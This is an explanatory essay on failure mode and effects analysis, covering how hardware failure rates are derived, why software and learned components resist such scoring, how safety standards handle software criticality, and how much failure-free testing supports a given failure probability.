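# FMEA tables, software bugs and learned AI components: what can be scored and what cannot

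## How an FMEA table works and where its numbers come from

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method used in safety and reliability engineering, analysts list the ways each part of a system can fail, what could cause each failure, and what would follow from it. They record this in a table, working from individual parts up to the whole system. Many versions of the table have a column for the probability of each failure. An analyst can look up this figure for a resistor, but it is less clear what number to enter for a program or a model trained on data.

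Engineers designed the FMEA table for hardware. The US armed forces issued a procedure for the analysis in 1949, nine years before NASA was founded, though NASA often gets the credit, for instance in the Reliability Analysis Center's *Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1993), a guide from a center sponsored by the Department of Defense. NASA's contractors were using variants by the early 1960s, civil aviation followed in 1967, and Ford adopted the method in the 1970s after the trouble with its Pinto. The best-known version is the Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), which engineers usually cite as MIL-STD-1629A. The Department withdrew it in 1998 without a replacement, but people on military and space projects still use it.

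### The worksheet

A *fault* is a defect in an item, such as a hairline crack in a resistor or a wrong line in a program. A *failure* is the event in which the item does not do what its users require. An item can have a fault for years without failing. A *failure mode* is the way the item fails, as seen from outside, such as "no output" or "output too late". The Reliability Analysis Center gives the example of a transistor with a cracked die inside its package. The cracked die is the failure mechanism, and the open circuit that an engineer can measure across the terminals is the failure mode.

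Each row of the worksheet holds one failure mode of one item, so a resistor that can fail open, short-circuit or drift in value takes three rows. The columns of the 1980 standard are below, with an invented row for a resistor in the oil-pressure sensor of an air compressor.

| Column | What the analyst enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification number | A code that ties the row to a block diagram of the system | 3.2-R1-a |
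| Item | Name and drawing reference | Resistor R1, oil-pressure sensor |
| Function | What the item does, for itself and for its neighbors | Sets the level of the sensor's signal |
| Failure mode and causes | How it fails, and every probable independent cause | Open circuit; broken lead |
| Mission phase or operating mode | When the failure happens | Compressor running |
| Local effect | What happens to the item | No signal leaves the sensor |
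| Next higher effect | What happens one level up | Automatic shutdown has no oil-pressure reading |
| End effect | What happens to the whole system | Compressor runs dry of oil and seizes |
| Detection method | How the operator finds out | Oil gauge drops to zero |
| Compensating provisions | Design features or operator actions that limit the harm | Operator can stop the motor by hand |
| Severity | Category I (catastrophic) to IV (minor) | II (critical) |
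| Remarks | Recommendations, reasons for accepting the design | Consider a second sensor |

The analyst uses the three effect columns to trace a failure up through the system, for example from a broken lead to a seized compressor. An effect at one level becomes a failure mode at the level above. The analyst rates severity by the worst consequence that could follow, and assumes in each row that nothing else in the system has failed. The Department of Defense made an exception for failures that give the operator no sign. For these, the analyst must also consider what would happen if a second failure occurred on top of the hidden one.

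The standard includes a checklist to help analysts find failure modes: an item may operate too early, fail to start when it should, work intermittently, fail to stop, lose its output or give a degraded output. A program can fail in all of these ways, so software engineers can fill in the left-hand side of the table with little trouble.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, with the analyst starting from one unwanted event, such as the seized compressor, and working down through AND and OR gates to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The table misses these combinations because it takes failures one at a time. However, it covers every part, while fault trees cover only the events that someone thought to put at the top.

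The "item" column lists different things in different kinds of FMEA. In a *piece-part* FMEA, which the Department called the hardware approach, the rows are physical components, and the analyst needs finished schematics and a parts list. In a *functional* FMEA, the rows are things the system must do, such as "stop the motor when oil pressure falls". Engineers use it before anyone has chosen the hardware. They usually begin with the whole system and move down, though within each row they still reason from a failure to its effects. The Reliability Analysis Center lists software specifications among the documents required for a functional analysis. *Software FMEA*, whose rows are software functions, modules or variables, is closest to functional FMEA. In a *process* FMEA, the rows are the steps of a production or development process, and a failure mode is something that can go wrong in a step,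 such as a cold solder joint.

### The criticality number

Analysts who want to rank the rows by more than severity add a criticality analysis, and the table then becomes an FMECA (failure mode, effects and criticality analysis). In the 1980 standard the score for one failure mode is a product of four terms:

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's *failure rate*, the expected number of failures per hour of operation, and t is the number of hours the part runs in the mission. The failure mode ratio, α, is the share of the part's failures that take this form. The last term, β, is the probability that the effect in question follows when the part fails in this way.

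Suppose the compressor's resistor has λ = 2×10⁻⁸ per hour and runs for t = 10,000 hours. The expected number of failures of any kind is 2×10⁻⁴. If three failures in ten are open circuits (α = 0.3), the expected number of open circuits is 6×10⁻⁵. If the operator notices the dead gauge in time in half of those cases, then β = 0.5 and C = 3×10⁻⁵. Among 100,000 such compressors, each running 10,000 hours, about three would be expected to seize because of an open circuit in the resistor. The resistor's criticality number for a severity category is the sum of the scores of all its failure modes in that category.

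These values are invented but plausible. *MIL-PRF-39005G*, a US military specification for resistors, has reliability grades from 1.0 percent failures per 1,000 hours down to 0.001 percent, and the lowest rate equals 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. For α, the Reliability Analysis Center drew on about 50 sources, many of them analyses of failed parts, and found that 31 percent of failures in composition resistors were open circuits, 66 percent were changes in value and 3 percent were shorts.

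Analysts set β by judgment, not from such records. The Department offered only rough bands to guide them: 1 for an actual loss, between 0.1 and 1 for a probable one, and up to 0.1 for a possible one. The Center complained that analysts often misuse β, and gave the example of a train whose brakes lock. In its illustrative numbers, the train skids to a halt nine times in ten and derails one time in ten. An analyst who enters only the derailment captures the worst case but omits nine tenths of that failure mode's criticality.

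The formula also assumes that the part's failure rate stays constant over its life, since it multiplies λ by t. ReliaSoft, a vendor of reliability software, therefore treats the military formula as a special case. Its general version uses the probability that the part has failed by time t. With a constant rate, that probability is 1 − e^(−λt), which for the resistor is smaller than λt by only one part in 10,000. For a part that wears out, the probability can differ greatly from λt.

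When no failure rate is available, the standard lets the analyst choose a level from A ("frequent") to E ("extremely unlikely"). It defines each level as a fraction of the item's overall probability of failure, with A above 0.20 and E below 0.001. The Center called this definition incorrect, which seems right, since the analyst doesn't know the overall probability. It advised treating the levels as reference points and using judgment to tailor them to each application.

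### The risk priority number

The other common way of scoring asks for no failure rate at all. A team gives each failure mode three ranks, usually from 1 to 10: severity (S) for how bad the effect is, occurrence (O) for how often the failure happens, and detection (D) for how likely it is to escape notice. The *risk priority number* is their product:

RPN = S × O × D

The RPN runs from 1 to 1,000. With invented ranks of 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 5 for detection, the cold solder joint has an RPN of 120. If the factory adds an inspection that lowers the detection rank to 2, the RPN falls to 48, and the team records the new figure next to the old one.

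In the process FMEA that the Reliability Analysis Center describes, detection means catching the defect before the part leaves the plant, whereas the detection column in the military worksheet concerns an operator noticing a failure in service. The Center also let the analyst decide how many failures each occurrence rank stands for, provided the scale stays the same throughout the analysis. So a team can always fill in the occurrence column, for a solder joint or a program, even if no one has ever counted a failure. There is dispute over whether multiplying such ranks is legitimate.

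### What stands behind a failure rate

For decades, failure rates for electronic parts came from a military handbook, MIL-HDBK-217. Cottrell, Olson and Hierholzer (1978) describe the work behind one revision in *Passive Device Failure Rate Models for MIL-HDBK-217B*. They wrote to 560 contractors, institutions and government agencies and visited 47 sources. They tested no parts themselves, but collected field records covering more than 335 billion part-hours, about 244 billion of them on resistors. For power wirewound resistors in fixed ground equipment, they had 437 failures in 5.3 billion part-hours. To be cautious, they used the upper limit of a 60 percent confidence interval as the failure rate, which gave 0.083 failures per million hours.

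That number is meaningful for three reasons. First, there are a great many near-identical resistors, so 5.3 billion hours of operation can be collected across them. A single resistor would take some 600,000 years. Second, resistors degrade physically. Heat, voltage, age and small differences in manufacture spread their failures out in time, and the timing follows a probability law. Engineers call this kind of failure a *random failure*. Third, the record applies to new resistors, because they are made from the same materials in the same way and will probably behave like the earlier ones.

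A *systematic failure*, by contrast, results from a mistake in specification, design or manufacturing, and it recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it recur. Hardware has these failures too. For example, a resistor rated too low for its circuit will burn out in every unit that draws the full current, and data on how correctly rated resistors age won't predict that. Where the records allowed, Cottrell and colleagues removed secondary failures and errors of procedure or personnel from their counts, so the handbook's λ was not meant to cover everything that can go wrong with a part.

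Even for random failures, a rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. Composition potentiometers, a type of variable resistor, failed about 0.24 times per million hours in fixed ground equipment, 0.42 times in sheltered naval equipment and 2.05 times in mobile ground equipment. A failure rate therefore applies to a part under a particular *operational profile*, the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that the part meets in use. The existing handbook included a multiplying factor for each environment, but its predictions for these potentiometers were still 5 to 27 times the observed rates. Rates also varied widely between sources. Five sets of records on metal film resistors gave rates from 0.00024 to 0.25 per million hours, about a thousandfold range, and the team excluded the highest after a statistical test for outliers.

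Handbook predictions are even less reliable for new designs. *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, by Peter, Das and Pecht, reports that extrapolating the handbook's model for 4K memory chips to 64K chips gave a predicted mean time between failures of 13 seconds. The paper objects that the handbook methods fit curves to old field data, assume a constant failure rate and ignore how parts actually fail, and it calls their continued use "misguided and misleading". These objections don't apply to counting failures in a large population of the same part, but they do mean that the numbers in the hardware column are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. The Department of Defense also warned that criticality numbers rest on subjective judgments and are useful only for setting relative priorities. Anyone who says that software falls short of the hardware standard should compare it with these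 uncertain numbers rather than with an ideal.

### Software in the table

The scope clause of the Department's 1980 standard reads, "This standard does not apply to software." In 1993, the Reliability Analysis Center nevertheless included a row for software in an appendix of α values. The Center attributed 46 percent of software failures to design changes, 41 percent to design errors, 7 percent to user error and 6 percent to documentation error. These are causes, whereas the rows for resistors list failure modes. The percentages are also only shares of a total, so an analyst would still need λ, the number of software failures per hour, to calculate a criticality number. The appendix doesn't give λ for any part.

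An analyst can take a resistor's failure rate from field records, but it is less clear what such records would cover for a program. Copies of a program are identical, so they share every fault, and they do not age. Many engineers therefore hold that a bug is either present or absent and has no failure rate. Others use the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that an item fails on a single demand drawn from a stated operational profile.

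A *learned component* is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as an image classifier or a language model. It is software, and its copies are identical, like those of any other program. But its developers usually have an error rate for it, measured on test cases. That figure may not be suitable for copying directly into the occurrence column.

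## The view that a software bug has no failure rate

Engineers who hold that a bug has no failure rate accept that programs fail, but they argue that λ, the failure rate in the criticality formula, has no meaning for a program. In their view, code meets none of the conditions that make a resistor's failure rate meaningful, so the probability column should stay empty.

### The argument

An invented example is a program that reads a compressor's oil pressure and stops the motor when the pressure falls too low. The programmer wanted it to ignore low readings during a new machine's first hour, while oil fills the pipes. So the program keeps a count of hours run, which survives a restart, and skips the pressure check while the count is below 1. The count is stored as a signed 16-bit number, which has a maximum of 32,767. An hour after reaching that, it rolls over to −32,768. That is below 1, so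 the program skips the check again and no longer stops the motor when the oil pressure is too low.

The bug is in the program from the day it ships. Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) build on this point in *Identification and Analysis of Failure Modes in Digital Instrumentation and Controls (DI&C)*, report RIL-1002, from about 2014. Following an international vocabulary of engineering terms, they define a failure as the loss of an ability that an item once had. A burnt-out resistor has lost an ability. The compressor program never had the ability to handle hour 32,768, so by this definition it was faulty from the start but has not failed. The staff therefore avoid the word "failure" for software and read the F in software FMEA as "fault". They quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson: "Software itself does not fail; it is a design for a machine".

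Part of this is a dispute about words. If a failure is any event in which an item does not do what its users require, then the program fails as soon as the oil pressure drops after hour 32,768. But the argument survives the change of definition. Let F be the set of all combinations of input and internal state for which a program gives a wrong result. For any one combination x,

P(failure | x) = 1 if x is in F, and 0 if it is not.

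The code determines which inputs are in F, and the code itself has no failure probability between 0 and 1. Opponents reply that the inputs arrive at random. Some bugs look random even to the people who wrote the program. In a *race condition*, for example, the result depends on which of two processes reaches a shared resource first. Defenders of the view can count that timing as part of the input x.

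Heat, age and differences in manufacture do not act on code. The chip that runs the program does age, and a fault in it can flip a bit. The NRC staff mention a single-bit hardware fault that brought down Amazon's S3 storage service in 2008, but a failure like that belongs in the chip's row of the table, with the chip's λ. In a single compressor, the bug in the hour count can look like a part wearing out, because the trouble starts after almost four years of running. But if 100,000 compressors start on the same day and never stop, the bug will remove the protection from all of them in the same hour, whereas wear would spread their failures over many years.

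A spare copy of a program protects against failure much less than a spare part does, because both copies have the same bugs. If a pressure sensor has one chance in 1,000 of failing during a mission, and two sensors fail independently, the chance that both fail is one in a million. A second copy of the program, with the same pressure reading and hour count, gives the same wrong answer at the same moment. ECSS's *Software dependability and safety* (2017), a handbook that European space agencies and companies produce together, applies this to spacecraft, which typically have one set of software for normal operation and another for a protective "safe mode". Any component the two sets share can make both fail. Separate teams could write different versions of the same program to run side by side, but ECSS calls this controversial and leaves it off its list of recommended methods.

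Shared bugs also limit how much running many copies of a program can reveal about its failure rate. The military handbook's resistor failure rate is based on 5.3 billion part-hours from parts that could each fail at a different time. A thousand copies of a program given the same input provide only one observation, because they all have the same bugs.

Repairs cause a further difficulty. When a technician replaces a burnt-out resistor with another of the same type, the compressor is the same system as before and its service record continues. Reinstalling a faulty program brings the fault back, so someone has to change the code, and the NRC staff point out that the result is no longer the same system. The new version lacks the old bug and may have a new one, so the old version's failures are poor evidence about it. The staff contrast digital safety systems in nuclear plants with squirrel-cage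 induction motors, a common industrial type. The motors vary widely in size and speed, but all have a stator, rotor, housing, shaft and bearings, so engineers can pool their records. The digital systems differ too much in design and use for that, and the staff describe their operating data as "statistically insignificant, spotty, and scattered". They admit that the motor data are imperfect too, because they found failure counts by component but none for the individual failure modes.

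Another argument for leaving the occurrence column empty may be the most persuasive. Once someone finds the error in the hour count, a programmer will fix it, so it won't need a rate. An occurrence score could therefore describe only undiscovered bugs, and there may be none. An engineer might be 90 percent sure that none remain, but that figure would measure the engineer's confidence, not how often a failure occurs.

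### What the standards use instead

The people who write safety standards mostly make a weaker claim than the NRC staff do. They hold that nobody can determine the probability well enough to use it, and they leave open whether it exists.

Under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, analysts normally rate a risk by its severity and probability, but Section 4.4 has separate rules for software. These rules bind any contractor whose contract invokes the standard. LDRA's *MIL-STD-882E*, a guide from a vendor of software testing tools, reproduces the reasoning that determining the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best and cannot be based on historical data". Most software serves one particular application, and engineers cannot estimate its reliability as they do for hardware.

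The Department instead uses the *software control category*, which grades how much control the software has over dangerous hardware. *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012) reproduces the five definitions, which are shortened below, with invented examples for the compressor.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | The software controls the hardware, and nothing else can step in to prevent an accident | Only the program can stop the motor |
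| 2. Semi-autonomous | Independent safety mechanisms have time to step in, or the software displays a warning on which an operator must act at once | A separate pressure switch can also cut the power |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Someone or something else must complete the software's command, and there are several independent backups | The program requests a restart, an operator confirms it, and two switches can block it |
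| 4. Influential | The software informs an operator's decisions, but no action is needed to avoid an accident | The program logs oil pressure for planning maintenance |
| 5. No safety impact | The software neither controls dangerous hardware nor provides safety information | The program counts hours for billing |

The analyst starts from a hazard and looks up its severity and the software's control category in a matrix. The matrix gives a criticality index from 1 to 5, which determines how much checking the developers must do. *Verifying Software Control Categories (SCCs) Using Quantitative Fault Tree Analyses (FTAs)* (Smith, 2018) lists the tasks for each index. At index 1, the developers analyze the requirements, architecture, design and code, and test in depth for safety. They can omit the code analysis at index 2, and both the code and design analyses at index 3. At index 4, they only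 need to test for safety, and at index 5 the software has no bearing on safety. If the developers don't do the required work, the analyst assigns the hazard a risk level that reflects this.

According to *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022), no other standard uses control categories in this way. A category measures how much depends on the software, not how likely the software is to be wrong. If engineers fit a separate pressure switch to the compressor, the program moves from category 1 to category 2 even though its code has not changed.

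The current edition, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), amends the 2012 text. The categories are still in use. In a supplement for one of its test centers, the Air Force (2026) only replaces the numbers 1 to 5 with the letters A to E. The standard may be revised, since DeLuca reported in 2024 that a working group had identified 62 gaps in it.

Sometimes analysts need a number anyway, because they cannot calculate the probability at the top of a fault tree without one for every event below. Smith quotes a rule from the handbook that accompanies the military standard, which says that software errors get a probability of 1 unless some analysis justifies a lower figure. Smith then applies the rule, using assumed values for everything else. If the software error alone can cause the accident, the probability of the accident is 1. If an operator must also fail to respond to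 a warning, at one chance in 1,000, it is 10⁻³. If instead two independent safety mechanisms must also fail, at one chance in 10,000 each, it is 10⁻⁸. In the criticality formula, this amounts to no longer estimating λ, the failure rate, while still estimating β, the probability that harm follows once the failure has happened.

Smith's largest example is a good argument for this rule. In a fault tree for a fictitious launching system, the probability of an inadvertent launch is about 10⁻⁶ when every software failure has a probability of 1. When Smith lowers those software probabilities to 0.1, the result falls to about 4×10⁻¹², a drop by a factor of more than 250,000. The drop is this large because the calculation multiplies the probabilities of several software failures together. An analyst could therefore make the system look hundreds of thousands of times safer by entering 0.1 without any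 evidence for it.

The medical software standard IEC 62304 contains a similar rule with a narrower scope. The Johner Institute, which advises medical device makers, quotes the wording since the 2015 amendment as "Probability of a software failure shall be assumed to be 1". This applies only when a manufacturer assigns its software to a safety class. For the risk analysis, the Institute writes that manufacturers will want to estimate the actual probability of software defects. So some people who work with the rule think this probability can be estimated.

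ECSS has gone further than the others. Its 2017 revision removed every reference to software FMECA. ECSS bases the criticality of software on severity, with an allowance for other safeguards, and excludes probability. It also advises against software reliability models, which are meant to predict how often a program will fail, because their assumptions do not fully hold for the vast majority of custom-built software, such as the programs on spacecraft. This is an objection to the available methods, and ECSS even grants that software-caused failures "often appear to occur randomly", because the conditions that trigger them are so hard to predict.

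Customers still ask for numbers. ECSS gives the example of a ground station, consisting mainly of software and ordinary workstations, that must deliver 98.5 percent of its processed data complete and on time. ECSS expects the supplier to show that it has used suitable engineering methods, and leaves the customer to judge whether they are enough. Availability assessments for spacecraft usually leave out the on-board software. That is consistent with the view that software has no usable failure rate, but the resulting figure omits one of the things most likely to stop the spacecraft working.

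DO-178C, civil aviation's guidance for airborne software, follows the same general pattern. According to LDRA, developers first assess how severe the consequences of a software function could be, which helps determine how rigorously they must design, test and verify it. DO-178C sets objectives they must meet at each level of rigor, whereas the military handbook gives only example tasks, which the developers and their customer can adapt to the program.

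### The table without probability

Most of the FMEA worksheet is still usable without a probability column. ECSS has a procedure for filling in the rest. For each function of the software, the analyst first considers what happens if the program does not perform it, performs it wrongly (for example, with bad data), or performs it at the wrong time. For the compressor program, the corresponding failures are a missing stop command, a stop command when the pressure is fine, and a stop command that arrives too late.

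The analyst also records whether the underlying error is transient or permanent. A transient error, such as an overload, goes away after a restart, but a permanent one, such as a division by zero, comes back. ECSS calls for separate entries for the two because they can need different remedies.

Tracing the effects is harder than for a resistor, partly for organizational reasons. The company that writes the software is often a subcontractor and may not know what other protection the system has. ECSS therefore distinguishes three cases:

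- If the effects stay inside the software product, the analyst records only the local effects and gives the failure mode the lowest severity, level 4.
- If they cross its boundary and match a system failure that the customer has already identified, the analyst enters that failure as the end effect and uses the customer's severity level.
- If they cross the boundary but match nothing on the customer's list, the analyst writes "Propagates through interfaces" and sends the row back to the customer's engineers to work out the rest.

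In the last case, the customer's engineers may learn of an accident they had not thought of. Here is an invented row for the compressor program.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component and function | Oil-pressure monitor; stops the motor when pressure is too low |
| Failure mode | Not performed: no stop command at low pressure |
| Possible cause | Hour count holds a wrong value, so the program skips the check |
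| Persistence | Permanent; a restart does not clear it |
| Local effect | Program treats the low reading as normal |
| End effect | Compressor runs dry of oil and seizes |
| Severity | 2 (critical), from the customer's analysis |
| Observable symptoms | Oil gauge at zero while the motor runs; impossible hour count on the display |
| Recommendations | Reject impossible hour counts; fit a separate pressure switch |

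The analyst can fill in this row without knowing about the 16-bit limit. In the detailed form of the analysis, the analyst supposes that each variable in the design in turn has a wrong value and traces the consequences through the program to its outputs. Doing this for the hour count is enough to show that the motor's protection depends on it. A programmer who then looks at how the count could go wrong has a good chance of finding the bug.

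The table can save money because each component takes the criticality of its own worst failure mode. In one of ECSS's examples, the software for a satellite's star tracker, an instrument that works out which way the satellite is pointing, belongs to the second-highest criticality category. The analysis might show that only the component for start-up and memory management can cause a failure that serious. The developers could then limit the most expensive checks, such as verification by an independent company, to that component. They must also show that the less critical components cannot disturb it, for instance by overwriting its memory.

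A safeguard outside the software, such as the pressure switch, can lower the software's category by one level. Suppliers often argue that the ability to correct a satellite's software in flight should count as such a safeguard. If the satellite can survive for only seven days in safe mode, ECSS accepts this argument only if the supplier can show that engineers could always find the cause, write and check a correction, and upload it within those seven days.

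The main drawback of leaving out probability is that the analyst can no longer rank rows of equal severity. Suppose one suspected weakness would matter every time the compressor starts and another only if three rare conditions coincide. If both would end in a seized compressor, they get the same grade, even though any sensible team would look at the first one first. The ECSS procedure aims for corrective actions that "reduce their likelihood of occurrence", meaning the likelihood of software errors, but gives the analyst no column in which to record that reduction. ECSS also acknowledges that the work is slow and tedious, requires knowledge of both the software and the whole system, and, like any FMEA, considers failures one at a time.

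### The US nuclear regulator's study

The NRC staff wanted to know whether a table like this is good enough to judge a nuclear reactor's safety software. An advisory committee had raised concerns that nobody understood the failure modes of digital systems well, and in 2008 the Commission told the staff to report on this. In 2010 the staff interviewed a panel of experts and brought them together for a two-day meeting. They then consulted more experts and reviewed more than 150 documents, some of them unpublished.

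They began with the failure modes. The staff found eleven different lists and combined them into one with nine entries:

- no output on demand
- output without demand
- incorrect value
- incorrect timing
- output that lasts too long or too short a time
- intermittent output
- rapidly fluctuating output
- interference with another system
- "Byzantine" behavior, a kind of misbehavior in distributed systems that can affect their redundant parts

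The staff thought that this list could help people design a system or diagnose one in operation, but that a reviewer could not use it to decide how safe a system is, because that system might fail in a way not on the list. Michael Holloway, one of the experts, told them that with any moderately complex system "you can never be sure that you've got a comprehensive set". This problem is separate from the missing failure rate. It affects the table's list of failure modes, which looked like the easiest part to fill in, because an analyst can always write down some failure modes for a program but can't tell when the list is complete.

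The staff also found six methods of software FMEA, all adapted from methods for hardware. They differ mainly in how closely the analyst looks at the software. Lutz and Woodhouse applied theirs to the written requirements for 24 software modules on two spacecraft, using one table for data that could be missing, wrong, late or duplicated and another for events in the program. Hecht and colleagues worked from design diagrams and partly automated the process. Ozarin examined the code itself, asking what would happen if a variable took an unintended value. Snooke tried to automate this by translating the source code into a model and feeding faulty values through it, but the tool could handle only part of the Java language.

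The people who developed these methods found them useful during design, but the NRC staff found no sound technical basis for requiring nuclear companies to use any of them, and judged that their contribution to assurance would be "marginal". They gave several reasons. Even moderately complex software has a very large number of possible faults, and one part of a program can mask a fault in another. The effect of a fault can depend on timing or on very specific circumstances, so an analyst who has identified a fault may still not know what it will do. There is no standard procedure, and none of the methods works for every programming language or system. The methods also don't find faults that arise from interactions between systems. The staff also cite NUREG/IA-0254, a 2011 joint study with France's nuclear safety institute, in support. Some power plants had seen unexpected behavior from digital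 systems even after extensive FMEAs.

The study's evidence is limited to publications and expert opinion. The staff did not test the six methods on programs with known bugs to see how many each would find. They also judged the methods by a demanding standard, which was whether a regulator could rely on the results to conclude that a reactor's software is safe. A method could fall short of that standard and still be useful to developers.

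The staff mention one such case in a footnote. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) applied software FMEA to a small, critical software module and found a defect that could not be found by testing or formal verification (checking a program against its specification by mathematical proof). KAERI did not claim that the method would scale to the much larger systems in new reactors.

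## The view that software failures have a probability per demand

Engineers who developed the statistics of software reliability, among them John Musa, Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini and Peter Ladkin, accept that a bug is a fixed part of the code, but argue that the inputs that trigger it arrive at random, which is enough to give the program a probability of failure. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, blames part of the dispute on the term "systematic failure". The term correctly describes how a fault causes a failure, but an operator doesn't know when the triggering conditions will next occur, just as they don't know when a resistor will burn out.

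Even some critics of software failure rates accept that software failures have a probability. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) write that a program "is either correct or incorrect", and that in this sense its reliability is meaningless. But they add that the program receives a random sequence of inputs from its surroundings, so its errors also occur at random. Their objection, as the title suggests, is that nobody can measure the probability of failure when it has to be very small.

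### From a fixed bug to a probability

The definition builds on F, the set of combinations of input and internal state that the program gets wrong. Let P(x) be the probability, under the operational profile, that the next demand is the combination x. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, define the probability of failure on demand in a way that amounts to

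probability of failure on demand = sum of P(x) over all x in F

The code determines F, and how people use the program determines P(x). The traditional picture is an urn with a ball for every possible input, black if the program gets that input wrong and white if it gets it right. The colors never change, but someone who draws a ball at random can't predict its color.

The compressor program with the faulty hour count ignores low oil pressure whenever the count is negative, which first happens after 32,767 hours. A demand on this program is a drop in oil pressure while the motor is running. Suppose one customer replaces nearly all its compressors before 30,000 hours, so that only one pressure drop in a million happens on a machine with a negative count. This customer's probability of failure on demand is 10⁻⁶. A rental firm keeps some old machines, and one in 100 of its pressure drops happens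 while the count is negative. Its probability of failure on demand is 10⁻², 10,000 times higher, although both customers run the same code. In a plant whose compressors have all just passed 32,767 hours, the probability is 1 because every count is negative.

The probability of failure per demand therefore depends on both the program and how it is used. Littlewood notes that an operating system's reliability can differ greatly from one site to another, and that the statistical models cannot predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

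### How much testing a number needs

In practice nobody knows F, because developers who knew it would correct the code. Testers therefore draw demands at random from the operational profile, run the program on each and count the failures. For safety-critical software the count normally has to be zero. As Littlewood and Wright explain, customers commonly require developers to remove every known fault, so a test stops when it finds one.

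Suppose the true probability of failure on demand is p. The chance that the program handles n independent demands without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−np). Testers choose n so large that a program as bad as p would be unlikely to get through. For 95 percent confidence they set e^(−np) = 0.05, which gives np = ln 20 ≈ 3.0. For 99 percent they set it to 0.01, which gives np = ln 100 ≈ 4.6. So

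n ≈ 3/p for 95 percent confidence, and n ≈ 4.6/p for 99 percent.

Testers need about 4,600 simulated pressure drops without a miss to show with 99 percent confidence that the compressor program misses fewer than one drop in 1,000. For a program that runs continuously, the same calculation, with the failure rate λ in place of p, gives the required hours of operation without a failure.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Annex D of its Part 7 applies the testing bound to existing software with a record of use. The table below follows the copy in Daniels and Tudor (2022), *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, except for the last entry. The paper gives 4.6×10⁵ there, which looks like a misprint because it would make 99 percent confidence easier to reach than 95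 percent.

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands, 95% / 99% | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% / 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 3×10⁵ / 4.6×10⁵ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3×10⁹ / 4.6×10⁹ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 3×10⁴ / 4.6×10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3×10⁸ / 4.6×10⁸ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3×10³ / 4.6×10³ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3×10⁷ / 4.6×10⁷ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 3×10² / 4.6×10² | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁶ / 4.6×10⁶ |

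These figures apply to the strict end of each band. A program that barely qualifies for SIL 4 has a probability of failure on demand slightly below 10⁻⁴. Ladkin and Littlewood say that showing this with 95 percent confidence takes 3×10⁴ demands, a tenth of the annex's figure.

Civil aviation requires some flight-control systems to fail less than once in 10⁹ flight hours. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would need 3×10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. A thousand computers would cut this to about 340 years, provided each received its own random inputs. The military's resistor record covers even more hours, but it came from parts already in service, whereas aviation authorities need evidence before the aircraft carries passengers.

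Testing is much more feasible for software that rarely has to act. Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have at most one chance in 10⁹ of failing during ten hours, where each test takes a tenth of a second. If the system receives ten inputs per second in use, the expected test time is over a million years. With one input per day it is 1.3 years, because testers can run through centuries of demands quickly. They warn that real-time systems seldom receive inputs so infrequently, and that checking whether each answer is right often takes longer than running the program.

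Nuclear protection systems, which shut a reactor down when something goes wrong, are among the slow ones. The software for the Sizewell B power station in England originally had to meet a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. Littlewood reports that experts judged the evidence sufficient only for 10⁻³. The tests available at that stage were intensive but not statistically representative of real demands. Engineers re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that 10⁻³ was enough. The final version of the software later went through 5,000 simulated demands, slightly more than the 4,600 needed to show 10⁻³ at 99 percent confidence.

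If the program fails during such a test, someone corrects it and the testers must decide how much of their record still counts. Littlewood recommends treating the corrected program as new, because a bad correction could make it worse by any amount. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes Littlewood and Wright's alternative of keeping the whole record, including the failure, and assuming that the correction changed nothing. If every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, one failure raises the total number of demands needed for 99 percent confidence from about 4.6/p to about 6.6/p. With a target of 10⁻³ and a failure on demand 1,000, the testers would need about 5,600 further demands, compared with 4,600 if they started again. The 2025 paper calls keeping the record the more conservative choice, but that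 depends on when the failure happens. After a failure on demand 4,000, the testers would need only about 2,600 more, so starting again would be stricter.

### The conditions behind the table

According to Ladkin and Littlewood, a good many developers would like to look up their operating hours in the table and claim the corresponding SIL. This generally doesn't work, because the bound holds only under strict conditions:

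- Every demand starts from a known state, so that earlier demands cannot influence it.
- The probability of failure stays the same from one demand to the next.
- Someone notices and records every failure, including any that another failure hides.
- The future operational profile is identical to the one in the record.
- Nothing in the environment affects the program without appearing in the record.

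They insist on "identical" because of cases like maintenance modes. In some critical programs, a technician can open such a mode with a special combination of inputs, and the program then stops doing its normal job. The operating record probably leaves out these periods, since they seem irrelevant to normal use. If the special combination then occurs occasionally in a new application, the program will keep failing there, even though the two profiles otherwise match.

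The last condition is just as easy to break. The developer of one moderately critical system had tried to avoid any dependence on GPS signals, and assured the assessors that the software had none. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

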